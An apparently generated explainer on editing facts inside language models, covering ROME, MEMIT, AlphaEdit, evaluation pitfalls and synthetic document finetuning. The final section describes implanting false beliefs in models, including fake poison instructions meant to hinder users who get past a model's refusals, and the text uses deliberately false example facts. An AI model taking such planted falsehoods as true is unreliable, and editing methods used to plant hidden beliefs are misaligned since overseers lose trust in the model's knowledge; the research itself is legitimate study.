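# Editing the knowledge and representations of neural networks, and verifying whether the edits improve accuracy

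## What is edited when a network's knowledge is edited?

Knowledge editing means changing how a trained neural network treats a chosen fact without retraining the network from scratch. The network is usually a large language model, which has learned to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it. Some of what such a model learns is wrong from the start, and some becomes outdated, as when a country gets a new president. Training a new model to fix a few facts costs too much, as He, Song and Sun note in *Knowledge Updating?* (2025), so researchers look for ways to alter the existing one. The field grew quickly. Hase, Hofweber and colleagues counted at least 17 papers from 2023 alone in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* (2024). Representation editing, a related practice, changes the numbers a network uses to encode some property, which need not be a fact, often while the network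 is running.

### From text to the next word

The language models discussed here are transformers, a type of network that processes text in a stack of similar layers. A transformer first splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. GPT-2 and GPT-J, two older open models still used in editing experiments, have vocabularies of about 50,000 tokens. An uncommon name can take several tokens. For example, the name of the Italian sprinter Pietro Mennea is split into "Piet", "ro", "Men" and "nea". The model then looks up each token's vector, a long list of numbers, in a table.

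From then on the model keeps one running vector at each token's position and updates it layer by layer. Researchers call this running vector the residual stream. The largest GPT-2 has 48 layers. A more recent model of the Llama type, which *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) describes, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers at every position. Each layer adds two contributions to what is already there:

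$$h_i^{(l)} = h_i^{(l-1)} + a_i^{(l)} + m_i^{(l)}$$

Here $h_i^{(l)}$ is the running vector at position $i$ after layer $l$, $a$ is the output of attention, and $m$ is the output of the feed-forward block. Only attention moves information between positions. It adds to each position's vector a weighted mixture of information from earlier positions, but not later ones, so only the last token of a prompt has access to the whole prompt. The feed-forward block works on each position separately. It multiplies the vector by one matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. Several of the best-known editing methods rewrite that second matrix.

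After the final layer, the model turns the vector at the last position into a score for every token in the vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the step as

$$p(x_{t+1} \mid x_{\le t}) = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{LN}(h_L))$$

where LN rescales the vector, $W_U$ holds one row per vocabulary token, and softmax makes the scores positive and sum to one. The program running the model picks a token, attaches it to the text, and repeats the whole procedure for the next.

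An edit can change a network's weights or its activations. Weights are the entries of the network's matrices, and GPT-J has 6 billion of them. Training sets the weights, which then stay the same for every input, so changing one can affect how the model processes any later input. Activations are the vectors that the model computes from one particular input. They are gone when the computation ends, so changing one affects only that run.

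A language model recalls a fact through several steps of computation, not by looking up a readable entry in its weights. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) studied these steps by switching off parts of the computation in GPT-2 and GPT-J, using about 1,200 prompts per model that the model completed correctly. In the early layers, the feed-forward blocks enrich the vector at the last token of the subject's name until it encodes many things about the subject. For the American footballer Joe Montana, the enriched vector in GPT-J points towards tokens such as "NFL", "quarterback" and "retired". Information about the relation (what the prompt asks about Montana) then moves to the last position in the prompt, and attention in the upper layers extracts the matching attribute. Blocking attention from the last position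 to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers reduced the probability of the right answer by up to 60%.

The extraction step appeared in roughly 70% of predictions, so the account does not cover many facts. Researchers also disagree about how localized a fact is. He et al. cite a rival view that many facts are stored across many shared neurons, so any change to the weights for one fact disturbs others.

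### One fact and the places to change it

Editing research usually writes a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) uses this form for CounterFact, a collection of test edits that became a standard benchmark. Its first record, which *CollabEdit* (2024) reprints in full, contains the triple (Danielle Darrieux, mother tongue, French), whose subject is a French film actress. An unedited model that has learned the fact completes "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is" with "French". The edit target, the new answer that the edit should install, is "English".

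One way to make this edit is to calculate a small change to the weights in one or more feed-forward matrices, chosen so that the prompt now leads to "English", and save the altered model. Another is to leave the weights alone and add or replace an activation vector at some layer each time the model runs. A third is to finetune the model on text in which Darrieux grew up speaking English. Finetuning also changes the weights, but the researcher chooses the documents and the training procedure determines which weights change. A finer classification by He and colleagues has five families of methods, which include training a second network to predict the right weight change and keeping new facts in an external store so the model retrieves them from there.

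A model's answer can also be changed without editing its weights. *Persuasion Tokens for Editing Factual Knowledge in LLMs* (2026) and *How to Make LLMs Forget* (2024) both show the Darrieux change made through the prompt alone. The prompt contains worked examples about other people, followed by the new fact and then the question. In some examples the answer follows the new fact, while in others the question is about someone the new fact doesn't concern, and the answer stays the same.

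When there are more than a handful of facts to update, a retrieval system can find the right text for each question. In He and colleagues' version, a search component pulls the most relevant passages from a store of updates, the model checks whether they are relevant to the question, and only those that are go into the prompt. They compared this system with ten editing methods on three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and advise against changing weights for minor updates. Although they were testing their own system, it is fair to expect an edit to the weights to offer something that a sentence in the prompt does not. One possible advantage is permanence, since a model that relies on retrieval goes back to its old answer whenever the search misses the right passage.

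### Scoring an edit

Three measures appear in nearly every paper. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts on which the model gives the edit target. Generalization is the share of rephrased prompts on which it does so. Specificity, which many papers call locality, is how far the answers to unrelated prompts stay as they were. For Darrieux the CounterFact record supplies prompts of each kind:

| Measure | Sample prompt | Successful answer |
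|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is | English |
| Generalization | Danielle Darrieux spoke the language | English |
| Specificity | The mother tongue of Léon Blum is | French |

The rephrased prompts are odder than the table suggests, because each begins with an unrelated sentence to put the name in an unfamiliar context. One of these sentences is about a character called Yossel who "goes still and dies". The specificity prompts name people like Blum and Montesquieu, who did speak French and about whom an imprecise edit is most likely to change the model's answers by mistake.

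Studies differ in what they count as a model giving an answer. Meng and colleagues count a CounterFact edit as effective if the model assigns "English" a higher probability than "French". This test is lenient because both answers could be improbable. Even before editing, the largest GPT-2 model assigned the false answer the higher probability in 22% of cases. A stricter test, common with the question-and-answer dataset zsRE, requires the target to be the most probable answer.

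The choice of unrelated questions matters even more, because a high specificity score can mean either that the edit was clean or that the questions were too remote to catch the damage. *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn* (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the zsRE style with an edit about the fictional universe that Superman belongs to. The rephrased question asks in which universe Superman exists, and the unrelated one asks who holds baseball's home run record, which an edit about Superman is unlikely to affect. Meng and colleagues found that specificity on zsRE stayed between 23% and 25% whichever method they used, and was about the same with no edit. On CounterFact, which tests specificity on neighbouring subjects, plain finetuning of GPT-J scored 100% for efficacy, but specificity dropped from 83% to 10%.

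Teacher forcing also complicates tests with longer answers. In this method, the tester gives the model the correct earlier words of the answer, and the model only has to supply the next one. For example, Gu and colleagues asked a model who discovered the asteroid 14 Irene. The right answer is John Russell Hind, but the unedited model answered "Aubert". Under teacher forcing, the tester supplies "John" and checks for "Russell", then supplies "John Russell" and checks for "Hind". A model that would have started with "Aubert" can still get most of the credit. Nobody supplies those words in ordinary use, and *The Mirage of Model Editing* (2025) showed that the practice inflates scores.

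A linear probe examines the network's internal activations, while the tests above examine only its output. The probe is a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum $w \cdot h + b$ of an activation vector $h$ and uses the result to predict whether some property is present. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, give the example of a probe that detects whether the input is French text. For the Darrieux edit, one could train a probe to distinguish the vectors of people whose mother tongue is French from those of people whose mother tongue is English, then see how it classifies her vector after the edit. Rai and colleagues caution that a probe establishes only a correlation, since the model may not use a property that can be read from its activations.

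### Changed output, changed knowledge, better accuracy

"The edit worked" can mean that the model's output changed, that the model now represents the new content as true, or that the model became more accurate. Evidence for one of these is often weak evidence for the others.

A changed output is the easiest effect to establish, since the efficacy metric measures it directly. According to Hase and colleagues, editing in practice means replacing an undesired answer to a particular prompt with a desired one, and everything else people hope for from an edit concerns other prompts.

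The claim about what a model holds true goes further. Meng and colleagues write on their project's web page that "knowing differs from saying", and they propose generalization and specificity as the marks of knowing. After an edit that moves the Eiffel Tower to Rome, the model's directions to the tower from Berlin should lead to Rome, and the locations it gives for other sights should not change. These requirements are sensible, but a model might meet them on a few rephrasings just because the edit has tied a name to a word. Testing the model on negated sentences about Darrieux is one way to check for this.

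In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) give an example that they take as a sign that the largest GPT-2 does not process an inserted fact as it did the original. Before editing, when the model completed "Elon Musk was born in", "South" (for South Africa) became the leading candidate at layer 42 of 48. After an edit to the weights at layer 17, "Germany" led from layer 24. This is only one example, so it doesn't show whether other edited facts behave the same way.

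Hase and colleagues raise the more basic question of whether a language model holds beliefs at all. A model learns from the writing of many people, and it may be closer to a simulator of those people than to an agent with its own opinions, in which case it is unclear whose belief an edit changes. They allow that later training towards truthful answers may give a model something like its own beliefs, but nobody knows to what extent. A behavioural reading avoids some of this difficulty by treating the model as holding the new content true to the extent that it uses that content in related tasks and keeps to it under pressure.

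An edit can succeed without making the model more accurate. Darrieux's mother tongue was French, so even a perfect edit in that example, one that generalized to every wording and disturbed nothing else, would leave the model with one more false belief than before. All 21,919 records in CounterFact have deliberately false targets. *Towards a Principled Evaluation of Knowledge Editors* (2025) explains that a model might have met a true target in training and could pass without the edit having done anything, whereas a false target will not have been in the training data. Success on such a test is evidence of control over the model's answers.

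A method's success at inserting falsehoods is poor evidence that it can correct mistakes. Hase and colleagues observe that almost all evaluations turn true answers into false ones, and they cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods proved easier than correcting mistakes. *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* (2026), which rechecks a prominent recent method, still uses CounterFact, a benchmark of false edits, as one of its two benchmarks. WikiBigEdit, described in *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (2026), is an exception because it draws more than 500,000 question-and-answer pairs from real changes in the public database Wikidata. Another exception is *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?* (2024), which gathered over 6,000 false answers that models had given, tried to correct them, and concluded that scores on the earlier benchmarks do not reflect how well the methods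 correct such errors.

Correcting a model's wrong answer may not make the model more accurate overall. *Representation Shattering in Transformers* (2024) studied models on synthetic data and found that such corrections lowered accuracy on other facts, including unrelated ones.

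## How does a change to a few weights replace one fact?

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced with the CounterFact benchmark, treats one feed-forward matrix in the middle of the network as a lookup table. It finds the entry for the fact's subject and changes what the table returns for it. Many later methods build on ROME. Methods of this family are called locate-then-edit because they first find where the model recalls a fact and then rewrite the weights there.

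### Finding the place

ROME's designers looked for the place to edit with causal tracing, which runs the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown". In the clean run, the researcher leaves the input unaltered and saves every activation. In the corrupted run, the researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "Space Needle" to obscure the subject, which makes the right answer, "Seattle", less probable. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) shows a case in which the probability of "Seattle" in GPT-J fell from 0.923 to 0.001. The restored run has the same noise, but the researcher puts back the activation from the clean run at one token and one layer. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, that activation carried information the model needed.

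Meng and colleagues did this for 1,000 facts that the largest GPT-2 knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points, from 27%. Restoring a single activation at the last token of the subject's name, at layer 15 of 48, recovered 8.7 of those points. Activations at the end of the prompt also had strong effects, as expected, because the model's answer is computed from that position.

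To find out which kind of block was responsible, they then restored the outputs of ten neighbouring layers at a time. At the last subject token, restoring the feed-forward blocks recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention recovered only 1.6. When they held the feed-forward blocks at that token in their corrupted state, restoring activations in the lowest layers no longer helped. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers take in a vector that identifies the subject and output the information the model has stored about it. They also conjectured that any one of those middle layers could store a given fact equally well.

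### Keys, values and the update

The second matrix of a feed-forward block, $W$, multiplies a vector $k$ to produce a vector $v$. Since the 1970s, researchers have interpreted such a matrix as a memory, in which $k$ is a key and $v$ is the value stored under it. These are unrelated to the "keys" and "values" in attention. In the Darrieux edit, the key is the activation inside the block when the model reaches the last token of her name. The value is what the block then adds to the running vector, which on this interpretation includes the information that she spoke French.

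ROME computes the key $k_*$ by running the model on the name with each of 50 short random texts in front of it and averaging the resulting activations, so that the key depends less on the surrounding words.

It finds the new value $v_*$ by gradient descent, with all weights frozen. It substitutes a trial vector for the block's output at the end of the name, measures how probable "English" becomes after "The mother tongue of Danielle Darrieux is", and adjusts the vector to raise that probability. A penalty discourages changes in how the model continues "Danielle Darrieux is a", so that the model still describes her as the same sort of person. The procedure requires only that $v_*$ make the model produce the target word, not that it encode the idea of a mother tongue. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, found that edited models tend to produce the target word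 even when the prompt is negated.

The remaining step is to change $W$ so that it returns $v_*$ for $k_*$. Many matrices would do that, and ROME picks the one that disturbs the rest of the memory least on average. Put the previously stored keys side by side in a matrix $K$ and their values in $V$, and assume that training has already made $W$ the best least-squares fit between them, which means that $WKK^{\top} = VK^{\top}$. This is an assumption about the network, which nobody has shown to hold exactly. ROME then minimizes $\|W'K - V\|^2$ under the condition that $W'k_* = v_*$. The standard method for such problems introduces an unknown vector $\Lambda$ and gives

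$$W'KK^{\top} = VK^{\top} + \Lambda k_*^{\top}$$

Subtracting the equation for $W$ and writing $C$ for $KK^{\top}$ leaves $(W' - W)C = \Lambda k_*^{\top}$, and therefore $W' = W + \Lambda (C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}$. The condition on $k_*$ fixes $\Lambda$, and the result is

$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying both sides by $k_*$ confirms that the edit does what it should. The fraction's denominator cancels against the same product in the numerator:

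$$W'k_* = Wk_* + (v_* - Wk_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*} = v_*$$

The matrix $C$ is the uncentred covariance of the keys. It records how strongly each pair of key components tends to be large together, without subtracting their averages. Nobody has the full set of keys from a model's training, so ROME estimates $C$ from the keys the model produces on Wikipedia text.

The update is a column of numbers multiplied by a row of numbers, which makes it a matrix of rank one and gives the method its name. It can change every entry of $W$, so "a few weights" means one of the network's many matrices. This structure also leaves a detectable pattern in the weights, which *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) uses to identify the edited layer.

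The update is divided by $(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}k_*$, so it becomes enormous when this denominator is very small. Benz and colleagues used ROME to edit the largest GPT-2 to place China in Antarctica, with a prompt that began with the single token "China". The denominator and the size of the update were both outside their normal ranges by a factor of a thousand, and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose 50-fold. A similar edit to Germany's capital, with "Germany" in the middle of the prompt, did not cause this damage.

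### The same edit in two dimensions

With keys and values of only two numbers each, the whole calculation fits on a few lines. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, which returns every key unchanged, and let

$$C = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad k_* = \begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad v_* = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The gap between the desired and the current value is $v_* - Wk_* = (-1, 1)$. Next, $C^{-1}k_*$ is $(4/3, -2/3)$ and the denominator is $4/3$, so the row in the update is $(1, -0.5)$. Multiplying the column by the row and adding the result to $W$ gives

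$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0.5 \\ 1 & -0.5 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0.5 \\ 1 & 0.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The edited key $(1, 0)$ now returns $(0, 1)$, as intended. But the edit also unintentionally changed the output for the key $(0, 1)$ from $(0, 1)$ to $(0.5, 0.5)$.

The reason is that the off-diagonal entries of $C$ are 0.5, so keys with a large first number usually have a large second number too, and ROME limits changes to the outputs for these typical keys. The edit moves the output for any key by the gap $(-1, 1)$ times a factor, here the key's first number minus half its second. The factor is 0.5 for the key $(1, 1)$ and zero for $(1, 2)$. If ROME ignored $C$ and used $k_*$ alone, the factor would be the key's first number. The output for $(0, 1)$ would then stay the same, but the outputs for $(1, 1)$ and $(1, 2)$ would each move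 by the full gap. Averaged over keys with this covariance, using $C$ reduces the squared disturbance by a quarter, but it changes the output for an unusual key like $(0, 1)$.

A real feed-forward block has thousands of dimensions, which leaves much more room between keys. The same arithmetic still applies, so an edit changes the output for every key whose factor is not exactly zero.

### Many facts at once

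ROME handles one fact at a time. In MEMIT, which Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, designed for thousands, the condition that each new key must return exactly its new value is gone. MEMIT instead minimizes the total squared error over old and new facts together. The change to one matrix becomes

$$\Delta = RK_1^{\top}(C_0 + K_1K_1^{\top})^{-1}$$

where $K_1$ holds the keys of all the new facts, $R$ holds the gaps between the desired values and the current ones, and $C_0$ is the covariance of ordinary keys times a constant that sets how much the old facts count.

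With $C_0$ equal to the $C$ of the example, the formula maps the edited key $(1, 0)$ to about $(0.43, 0.57)$, a little over halfway to its target. The unedited key $(0, 1)$ now maps to about $(0.29, 0.71)$, closer to its original value than after ROME's edit. So MEMIT leaves the edit incomplete to reduce the disturbance to other keys, and the constant in $C_0$ sets the balance.

MEMIT makes up for the incompleteness by editing several layers (3 to 8 in GPT-J). For each fact, gradient descent first finds a running vector after layer 8 that would make the model give the new answer. The update at layer 3 is then meant to close a sixth of the gap to that vector, the update at layer 4 a fifth of what remains, and so on until layer 8, where the update is meant to close the rest. MEMIT runs the model again after updating each layer, because changes to lower layers alter the keys at higher ones.

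In 2022, Meng and colleagues used MEMIT to insert 10,000 true facts from zsRE into GPT-J. They reported an efficacy of 96.7%, against 21.0% for ROME, which was applied to one fact after another. Both methods eventually damage a model when edits are made sequentially, but *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) found that MEMIT lost just over a third as many earlier edits as ROME.

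### Protecting chosen keys

MEMIT still trades new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to remove the trade-off by allowing only those updates that do nothing to a chosen set of keys. Let $K_0$ hold the keys to preserve. AlphaEdit multiplies the update by a projection matrix $P$ with the property that $PK_0 = 0$, so that

$$(W + \Delta P)K_0 = WK_0$$

The preserved keys return the same outputs as before, whatever $\Delta$ is. To build $P$, AlphaEdit collects keys for 100,000 Wikipedia facts and finds the directions in which those keys have almost no component, called the null space. $P$ then removes every part of the update that acts along other directions.

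Suppose the preserved key in the two-dimensional example is $(0, 1)$. The only direction in which it has no extent is the first axis, so $P$ keeps the first column of ROME's update and sets the second to zero:

$$W' = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} -1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Now $(1, 0)$ returns its new value $(0, 1)$, and $(0, 1)$ returns $(0, 1)$ as it did at the start. (AlphaEdit's full formula also penalizes large updates. In an example this small, the penalty would stop the edit halfway, at $(0.5, 0.5)$, though $(0, 1)$ would stay just as safe.)

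The protection covers only the keys on the list. The unlisted key $(1, 1)$ returns $(0.5, 1.5)$ after ROME's edit and $(0, 2)$ after the projected edit, which is twice as far from its original value. If $(1, 1)$ were also on the list, the two preserved keys would span the whole plane and no edit would be possible. Real networks come close to this situation because 100,000 keys far outnumber the dimensions of their space, and directions in which the keys have exactly zero extent are rare. Fang and colleagues therefore treat a direction as empty when its eigenvalue, which measures the keys' extent along it, is below 0.01. Their proof assumes exact zeros, so in practice the method preserves the listed facts only approximately.

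For a series of edits, AlphaEdit's complete update is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^{\top}P\,(K_pK_p^{\top}P + K_1K_1^{\top}P + I)^{-1}$$

where $K_p$ holds the keys of earlier edits, which the method tries to keep as well, and $I$ comes from the penalty on large updates.

*Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"* independently confirmed the main numbers. After 2,000 CounterFact edits in batches of 100, efficacy was above 99% on all three of the original models. Specificity on Llama 3 8B fell from 89% to 69%, much as Fang and colleagues had reported, so the model's answers about many neighbours of the edited subjects changed despite the projection. Efficacy had dropped to about half by 5,000 edits.

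How well the method works also depends on how a model is built. It reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5 3B but only 45% on Gemma 2 2B, probably because Gemma 2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the running vector, so the change added differs from the one the formula calculates. AlphaEdit also failed on Phi-3, but that failure is harder to interpret because the unedited model hardly distinguished "Paris" from "Berlin" in this test setup.

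### Several facts about one subject

In all three methods, the key comes from the subject's name and the text before it, because a left-to-right model processes the name before the rest of the question. Two facts about the same person therefore have nearly the same key, and a matrix can return only one value for each key. If ROME changes Darrieux's mother tongue and then her profession, the second edit replaces the value from the first. The first fact survives only if the new value also happens to encode it. If MEMIT is given both facts in one batch and their keys are identical, the best it can do is aim for the average of the two values. AlphaEdit's term for earlier edits doesn't resolve the conflict either, because it would protect the output that the new edit has to change.

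Duan, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters*, tested whether this happens in practice. CounterFact averages only 1.1 records per subject, so they built a benchmark, S2RKE, with 4,503 subjects and an average of 4.9 records for each. They applied six editors to GPT-2, GPT-J and Llama 2 7B, with either all edits about one subject or each about a different one. ROME, MEMIT and the related editor PMET did significantly worse when the edits shared a subject.

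Two further tests suggest that the shared key is the cause. In a series of edits, the first edit scored much lower when the last one concerned the same subject than when it concerned a different one. In GPT-J, the keys of two edits to the same subject had a similarity close to 1, and in those cases the first edit succeeded much less often.

Edits that shared a subject hardly interfered with each other in the other three editors, which included finetuning and MEND, but those editors were less effective to begin with, so their performance had less room to fall. This interference matters for realistic updates because when someone changes jobs, their employer, title and city may all change at once. A benchmark with one edit per person cannot detect it.

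### Does it help to know where a fact is stored?

Locate-then-edit is based on the assumption that a fact is best overwritten where the model stores it. Meng and colleagues supported this with averages over many facts. In the largest GPT-2, ROME worked best when applied at the last subject token, and its edits generalized best around layer 18, close to where causal tracing had found strong effects. Hase and colleagues pointed out that these averages don't show whether tracing a particular fact can identify where to edit that fact.

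They traced 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J completed correctly. They then used ROME to edit each fact at nine layers between the first and the last, one layer at a time. They measured success as the fraction of the possible increase in the new answer's probability that the edit achieved. If localization guides editing, a fact should be easier to edit at a layer where its trace is strong.

The data did not bear this out. At layer 6, ROME's usual choice in GPT-J, the correlation between the strength of the trace and the success of the edit was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. Hase and colleagues also fitted regressions to see what predicts success:

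| Predictor | Share of variance in edit success explained |
|---|---|
| Layer edited | 94.7% |
| Strength of the trace | 1.6% |
| Both | 94.8% |

Many facts had their strongest traces in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, outside the range that ROME and MEMIT usually edit, but the methods still changed those facts.

ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer but the last, so facts edited at the same layer can't have differed much, which may have left tracing little to predict. But the finding held when success was measured by generalization and specificity, and also on GPT-2 and on zsRE. Hase and colleagues then tried other tasks, such as erasing a fact or strengthening one the model had already learned, with four editing methods. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points,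 although much of the variance remained unexplained. The link was clearest when the edit had to make the model give the right answer despite noise added to the subject, a task almost identical to the tracing procedure.

Hase and colleagues suggest that an edit can work at a layer other than the one that normally supplies the fact because every layer adds to the same running vector, and a strong enough addition at one layer can override what the others contributed. This fits the earlier conjecture that many middle layers could store any given fact, but it removes the reason for tracing each fact. They still credit causal tracing with showing that the last token of the subject matters, and ROME performs better when it edits there.

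More recent evidence supports the same conclusion about layers. Benz and colleagues used three wordings to trace the fact of the Eiffel Tower's location in the largest GPT-2 and got layers 12, 16 and 20. Two wordings about the Space Needle gave layers 14 and 18. These are single cases, but an editor who relied on them would have to choose a different layer for each wording of the same fact.

Localization has been more useful for finding out what the key consists of. Guo, Mao and Guo (2026), in *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models*, studied models that fill in hidden words anywhere in a text and can use the words on both sides. In LLaDA-8B, restoring any single feed-forward layer recovered at most about 3% of the lost probability, so tracing did not identify a single layer to edit. Restoring the attention of the first layer together with the next eight feed-forward blocks recovered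 94%. Further tests showed that this attention layer mixes the wording of the relation into the vector at the subject, so the key depends on both the relation, such as "mother tongue" or "profession", and how it is phrased.

Guo and colleagues used this to design an editor, Multi-View Edit. It makes many versions of one statement, each with different words hidden, including some that hide the subject and show the new answer. It then finds one value per direction that works for all the versions. On LLaDA-8B, accuracy on reversed questions, which give the object and ask for the subject, rose from 22.4% to 63.2%. Published editors for ordinary left-to-right models gained less than three points on such questions. Localization did improve editing here, but in a different kind of model, and more by guiding what goes into the key than by guiding which layer to edit.

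### Learned editors, added memories and current practice

Other methods train a second network, called a hypernetwork, to produce the weight change instead of using a formula. MEND's hypernetwork turns the gradient that ordinary finetuning would use for a new fact into a better weight change. RLEdit trains its hypernetwork with reinforcement learning, for long series of edits. Once trained, a hypernetwork produces an edit quickly, but Liu and colleagues object that it generalizes poorly to facts unlike those it was trained on. UltraEdit, from 2025, needs no such training and calculates each weight change in one step from an activation and its gradient.

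Memory-based editors leave the original weights unchanged. SERAC sends questions about edited facts through a separate set of parameters. GRACE keeps a codebook of activations, each paired with a replacement value that the model uses when a new input's activation is close enough. WISE adds a side memory and splits the edits among parts of it. These designs are more complex because the added memory grows as edits accumulate and the system has to decide for each question whether a stored edit applies. If it fails to recognize a question about an edited fact, the model gives its old answer.

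Locate-then-edit remains the most common approach to changing weights. Liu and colleagues list a series of descendants of ROME and MEMIT, most of which add some restraint on the update, and the 2026 tool by Benz and colleagues still offers both originals. Efficacy scores near 100% are no longer a good guide to which method works, however, because many of them come from comparing two probabilities or from teacher forcing. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EtCon*, made 1,000 edits one after another, let the models answer freely, and had another language model judge the answers. For Qwen2.5 7B they report:

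| Method | Efficacy, zsRE | Specificity, zsRE | Efficacy, CounterFact | Specificity, CounterFact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 4.4% | 28.5% | 1.0% | 36.9% |
| MEMIT | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| AlphaEdit | 15.9% | 6.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| WISE | 4.5% | 19.1% | 1.4% | 31.0% |
| GRACE | 4.8% | 28.1% | 1.9% | 36.8% |
| EtCon | 69.4% | 24.4% | 59.6% | 29.7% |

GRACE left unrelated answers almost untouched, but it also hardly changed the answers it was meant to edit. AlphaEdit scored zero on CounterFact, but it reached 99.8% on a smaller Qwen2.5 model in the reproducibility study. That study compared the probabilities of the two answers and made edits in batches of 100, while Li and colleagues made them one at a time, so the test and the procedure may both have contributed to the gap. The model also matters, since AlphaEdit reached 61.0% on CounterFact with Llama 3 8B under the same conditions.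 Li and colleagues were proposing the method that the comparison favours, and other groups may get better results from the older methods with different settings.

EtCon finetunes a few feed-forward layers instead of using a closed-form update. It trains them on the model's own reasoning, with the new answer substituted at the end, and limits how far any one example can shift the model's probabilities. It then applies reinforcement learning, in which the model answers the edited questions several times in its own words and gets a higher reward for answers that match the target and follow from the reasoning. Li and colleagues tested this second stage separately on Llama 3 8B with zsRE. Added to AlphaEdit, it raised efficacy from 18.7% to 50.4%, but on an unedited model only from 2.8% to 5.2%. Apparently AlphaEdit had written something into the weights that the model did not use when it answered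 freely. Getting the model to use it took another round of training, which loses much of the saving in compute that made a one-step change to a matrix attractive.

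## How does training on synthetic documents implant a fact?

Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) edits a model by training it on generated documents instead of using the formula. To change Darrieux's mother tongue, a researcher would have one language model write thousands of encyclopedia entries, interviews and festival programmes in which she grew up speaking English, then train another model to predict their text. In *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025) describe the procedure and test it mostly on falsehoods, because their aims require them. For example, a model that has learned wrong instructions for making a poison is less useful to someone who gets past its refusals. They define belief by the model's behaviour.

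### From one claim to 40,000 documents

One test claim is that cakes should bake at 450°F, not 350°F. To implant a claim like this, researchers first write a "universe context", several paragraphs describing a world in which the claim is true, with background, supporting reasons and consequences. Here the writer can settle questions that a bare fact triple leaves open. For example, if the claim is that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, the writer can decide whether the year changes length or something else keeps it the same.

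A language model then summarizes the universe context as a list of key facts. For each fact, it lists types of document that might mention it, turns each type into more specific ideas, and writes several full texts per idea. It then critiques and revises every text. Wang and colleagues at first reported that revision greatly strengthened the trained model's belief in the fact, but in June 2025 they found that a bug had kept the universe context from the model writing the first drafts, so some drafts contradicted it. After they fixed the bug, revision helped only modestly.

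Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used 40,000 synthetic documents per fact and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. They usually trained Llama 3.3 70B on one fact at a time. The synthetic documents averaged about 500 tokens, which makes 20 million tokens and cost around $80 per fact to generate. Each one began with a short tag. The training objective is the ordinary next-word loss, except that it skips the tag:

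$$L = -\sum_t m_t \log p(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $m_t$ is 0 for the tag's tokens and 1 for all others, so the model conditions on the tag but does not learn to generate it.

Most SDF experiments freeze the original matrices and train a low-rank adapter (LoRA), which adds the product of two thin matrices to a matrix $W$, limiting the rank of the change. Slocum and colleagues normally used rank 64. Rank 1, the same rank as a ROME update, worked much worse after one pass through the documents but recovered after ten. A low-rank change can therefore implant a belief if training runs long enough, although adapters usually alter many matrices and ROME alters only one.

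### Which documents work

Slocum and colleagues began one experiment with deliberately poor documents, which were vague, contradicted the universe context in places and contained placeholders such as "[Name Here]". They then had a model revise the set for one quality at a time. Making the documents consistent with the universe context, or making them state its content more directly, strengthened belief substantially. Making them more realistic had much less effect. Belief was about the same whether the documents cited well-known institutions, invented ones or none. Replacing technical language with everyday language weakened belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic, so the cause is unclear.

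Diversity mainly affects whether the model uses the fact in tasks that never mention it. Slocum and colleagues kept the total at 40,000 documents and varied the number of distinct prompts that generated them, down to a single prompt that produced only paraphrases of the universe context. More varied documents hardly changed answers to direct questions, but they made the model much more likely to use the fact in indirect tasks, such as estimating a bakery's maintenance budget. This may explain why Wang and colleagues found paraphrases about as good as documents when they showed the model both versions of a fact and asked which was true.

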